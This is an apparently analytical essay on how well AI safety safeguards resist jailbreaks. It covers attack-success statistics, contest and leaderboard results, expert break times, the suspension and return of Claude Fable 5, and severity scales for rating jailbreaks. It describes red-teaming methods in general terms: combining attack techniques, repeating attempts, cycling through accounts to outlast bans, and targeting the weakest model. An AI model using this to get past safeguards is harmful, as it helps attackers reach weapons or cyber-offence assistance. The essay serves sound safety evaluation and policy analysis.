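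The library could avoid the problem by letting its assistant answer only 50 fixed questions, because staff could check all 50 answers. If the assistant accepted any text, they would have to rely on tests. When a safeguard catches all of *n* randomly chosen dangerous requests, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in *n* requests of that kind. A perfect result on 10,000 requests is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 0.03 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

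Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity requests, but attackers look for requests that such a collection leaves out. Anthropic pays outside testers to do the same.

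## Whether attackers can find the failures, and at what cost

Testers and attackers both look for missed requests by trying one thing after another until something gets through. As in Goertzel's calculation, the chance of at least one success in *Q* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*Q*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public contests in which people try to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures *p* by using attacks from the contests to ask new models for help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives its results for three models from November 2026. The figures for 50 attempts come from the formula.

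| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

If each attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker reaches even odds after about 50 attempts, which one person can make in an evening. When the chance of success *p* is small, even odds take about 0.69/*p* attempts, so halving *p* only doubles the number of attempts needed. To raise that number to a million, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about seven in ten million.

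### Attempts that depend on one another

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. Someone who keeps sending slight variations of a prompt that the model refuses may never succeed. Attackers also differ in skill. If half of them had a 2.8 per cent chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average would still be 1.4 per cent, but only 38 per cent of attackers would succeed within 50 attempts, instead of the 51 per cent the formula predicts.

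Gray Swan's contests suggest that attackers vary a great deal in skill. Across 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 per cent of the messages broke a model. If each message had independently had that chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have broken a model, and the average person sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke one, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so skill may not explain the whole difference, but the average rate is clearly a poor guide to how either experts or beginners do. Gray Swan tests new models with attacks from its contests, so its percentages are probably closer to an experienced attacker's success rate than a beginner's.

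Attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 24 models in the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These models therefore have failures, and attackers can find them, at least when one answer is enough for the attacker.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A developer can reduce *Q* as well as *p*, by watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts. Suppose that after each failed attempt the developer closes the account with probability *b*. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

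*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* at 1.4 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, this is about 12 per cent, so the attacker needs about eight accounts on average. If *b* is 50 per cent, they need about 36. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires an identity check, but a minor one if each requires only a new email address.

The developer cannot close an account after just a few refusals, because safeguards also refuse harmless requests. If the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of an innocent person's requests, and each refusal has a 10 per cent chance of closing the account, that person has a 63 per cent chance of losing the account within 1,000 requests. Someone has to review more of the account's history before closing it, so the developer has to keep that history. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks,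 and acknowledges that the policy harms its relations with customers.

None of this limits someone who has downloaded a model's weights, since they can make as many attempts as their computer allows.

### Failures that are too hard to find

In cryptography, a successful attack normally exists. Anyone could type the 40-digit code that opens a safe, but a thief has almost no chance of guessing it.

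*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) describes a classification problem in which limits on an attacker's computing power protect the classifier. Small changes that fool the classifier exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power can find them, but one with a realistic amount would have to break standard cryptography to do so. Honest inputs come with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so an attacker who changes the input has to forge a new signature.

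The library could similarly print cards with approved questions, each followed by a 40-digit code computed from the question and a secret key. The assistant would answer only if the code was right. Some code would make it accept "Who killed the colonel?", so the existence claim would be true. But a reader who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²³ years on average to find it.

This works because the library chooses the questions in advance. Users of a general assistant write their own, and nobody knows how to make a missed request in ordinary language as hard to find as a signature is to forge. But in the spaces of independent parts that *Computational Concentration of Measure* covers, an attacker can find the errors efficiently. Garg and colleagues also proved that errors can exist without an attacker being able to find them only if some problems are computationally hard. Most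 experts believe such problems exist, but nobody had proved it when the paper was written.

This result shows that even when a learned classifier has failures, attackers may not be able to find them. Measurement is needed to tell whether they can find the failures of a particular chat model.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A successful jailbreak in Gray Swan's tests may give an attacker only one answer, but a serious project needs many. FAR.AI's July 2026 tests were stricter because they counted only universal jailbreaks.

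The tests in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 fixed attacks. The researchers built these by combining 67 techniques, collected mostly from public sources. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers paired the attacks with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that experts had reviewed to make sure they had little legitimate use. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

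Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area.

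| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area, but in the full report that is the cost of an attack that works in at least one area. Attacks found at random tended to work in only one.

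The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand random attacks without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so each model could have anywhere from zero to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among these combinations.

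In a sample of 600 answers that people had also labelled, the automated graders missed 23.6 per cent of the true jailbreaks and counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes. These errors could change whether an attack near the threshold counts as universal. With that rate of misses, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would appear to work on about 69 per cent and would not qualify.

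A more important limitation is that FAR.AI fixed every attack in advance. It left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay.

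The large differences between models suggest that jailbreaks don't have to be cheap to find. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, and say other developers could copy methods that are already public. A developer can also strengthen safeguards in one area and neglect the others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better or was worse in the other four areas.

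### The price in experts' time

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to break them, and it broke every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the institute's researcher Davies, reported that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

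Seven hours is a day's work for one expert, and a well-funded group can easily afford that. Someone without the skill may have to hire an expert or wait for one to publish a method. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes safeguards as improving.

Davies found that models' ability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, and credited improvements in resistance to investment in engineering. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks succeed less often as the target's lead in ability over the attacker grows. The two findings seem to conflict, but Panfilov and colleagues used other language models as attackers, and they also found that intensive safety training could outweigh ability.

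At the time of Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic said that its own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests that the time needed to find one had risen far beyond seven hours, although the teams worked separately, perhaps on the same ideas, so their combined hours are not equivalent to one long search. Anthropic still expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

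When several models can give the same help, attackers can choose the one that is easiest to break, as Timm and colleagues warn. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) exposed what they call the brittleness of the safeguards in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of it to write many of the harmful requests for its own tests. Strong safeguards on one model therefore mainly keep attackers from getting help that easier targets can't give.

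The prices also don't reflect how much each model's safeguards hinder ordinary users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that credits models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common kinds of attack.

### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

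In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about what should happen when someone finds a jailbreak in a widely used model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep its users from accessing this ability, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch.

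The Amazon researchers' report on how they got past Fable 5's safeguards soon reached the government. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an order that placed both models under export controls and barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

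The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

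The government still had good reasons to worry. The developer itself described the underlying model as uniquely capable of cyberattacks, and another large technology company had got past its safeguards within three days. Nobody could be certain that the method would work only on minor flaws. A narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a broader one, and proof of serious harm might come only after an attack. Anthropic's first public statement also mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and the company didn't disclose that Fable 5 had written code to demonstrate an attack until its fuller account of 30 June.

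Anthropic complied with the order but objected to the standard it implied. If a narrow jailbreak is reason enough to withdraw a model, a developer needs guardrails that nobody can bypass, and Anthropic suspected that no company could provide them. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

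Both sides agreed that someone had bypassed the safeguards, but they disagreed about whether that alone justified withdrawing the model or whether the jailbreak also had to give an attacker something new. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could reproduce the attack demonstration, which supports the company on this particular finding. This doesn't show that the government was wrong to act before it had those results, though a shorter or narrower restriction might have been enough.

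Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

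Even if the new classifier let only 1 per cent of attempts through, an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. The classifier therefore isn't enough by itself against someone who can keep trying. Anthropic answered that the model might give some information when an attempt got through, but not enough detail to help an attacker, and that the original finding lay within the safety margin.

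Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let outside researchers report jailbreaks through a public programme. The government let the model return without a promise of full robustness, so in practice it accepted imperfect safeguards.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

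| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
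| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or relied on an ability that would take a long time to protect.

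By this rule, the Amazon finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, since other models could do everything the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. On this scale, the search claim in the argument about unavoidable jailbreaks matters only if the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

That is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but the existing tools include other companies' models. If one capable model is easy to break, the same jailbreak on a rival adds little harm and gets a low score. Every developer could then excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's. The scale measures the harm that one jailbreak adds, so it can't by itself determine how strong safeguards should be across all models.

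Discoverability can also change suddenly. A technique that only one trusted researcher knows scores zero on this criterion, but it would get the full score as soon as someone posted it online. The developer would then have to grade it again, probably with less time to respond.

The scores also depend on who assigns them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* objects that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, using rules that outsiders can't see. It adds that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak, and that most existing programmes require overly broad confidentiality agreements. It calls on developers to set up public reporting channels and share how they judge severity. Anthropic's draft and its reporting programme partly do both, but the company still has an interest in a low score for its own product.

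In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a shared system for rating jailbreaks. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. These criteria overlap heavily with Anthropic's. An agreed scale would not have settled the dispute in June on its own, because somebody would still have had to test other models to measure the capability gain, but both sides would have known from the start that they needed this test.

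### How good the stolen answers are

A jailbreak does serious harm only if the model's answer is good enough to use. This is hard to measure because nobody can safely check whether instructions for a weapon work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbreaking the models and grading their answers.

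The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. In the worst case, it was 92 per cent. A model that normally solves 95 problems out of 100 would then solve about eight, even though the jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. Tests that count only whether a model complies can therefore greatly overstate the harm. But the tax varied a lot between jailbreaks, so an attacker could choose one with a low tax.

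The jailbreak tax also seems to be shrinking as models improve. Timm and colleagues conclude in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that developers cannot rely on it for safety.

Even if a jailbreak makes a model's answers much worse, they may still be better than what the attacker could get elsewhere. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models exceed its baseline for human experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. If a model scored 60 per cent above that baseline and a jailbreak lowered its score by a fifth, it would still be 28 per cent above the baseline.

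A jailbreak that only slightly lowers a model's accuracy on each question can still make it much less likely to complete a long project, if the attacker can't tell which step is wrong. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time gets the whole project right 36 per cent of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, this falls to 12 per cent.

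FAR.AI's tests leave this part of the harm claim open. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was relevant, complied with the request and contained enough of the harmful details they were looking for, but they did not check whether those details were correct. The $58 attack on Grok 4.5 therefore produces answers that look useful, but it is unknown how much they would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues also cite cases in which people used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and in which states used them for cyberattacks. These cases show that misuse happens, but they support the harm claim only if the model gave help that a safeguard was meant to withhold and that the attacker could not have found elsewhere.

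Errors in a jailbroken model's answers provide less protection when an attacker can easily detect them. In software, an attacker can run the code, see that it fails and ask again, so a wrong answer may delay them by only a few minutes. In biology, checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work, and someone without training may not know why an experiment failed. The same jailbreak tax is therefore a much smaller obstacle to a cyberattack than to a biological one. But models can also help troubleshoot failed experiments, and the AI Security Institute found that the best models were up to 90 per cent better at this than human experts.
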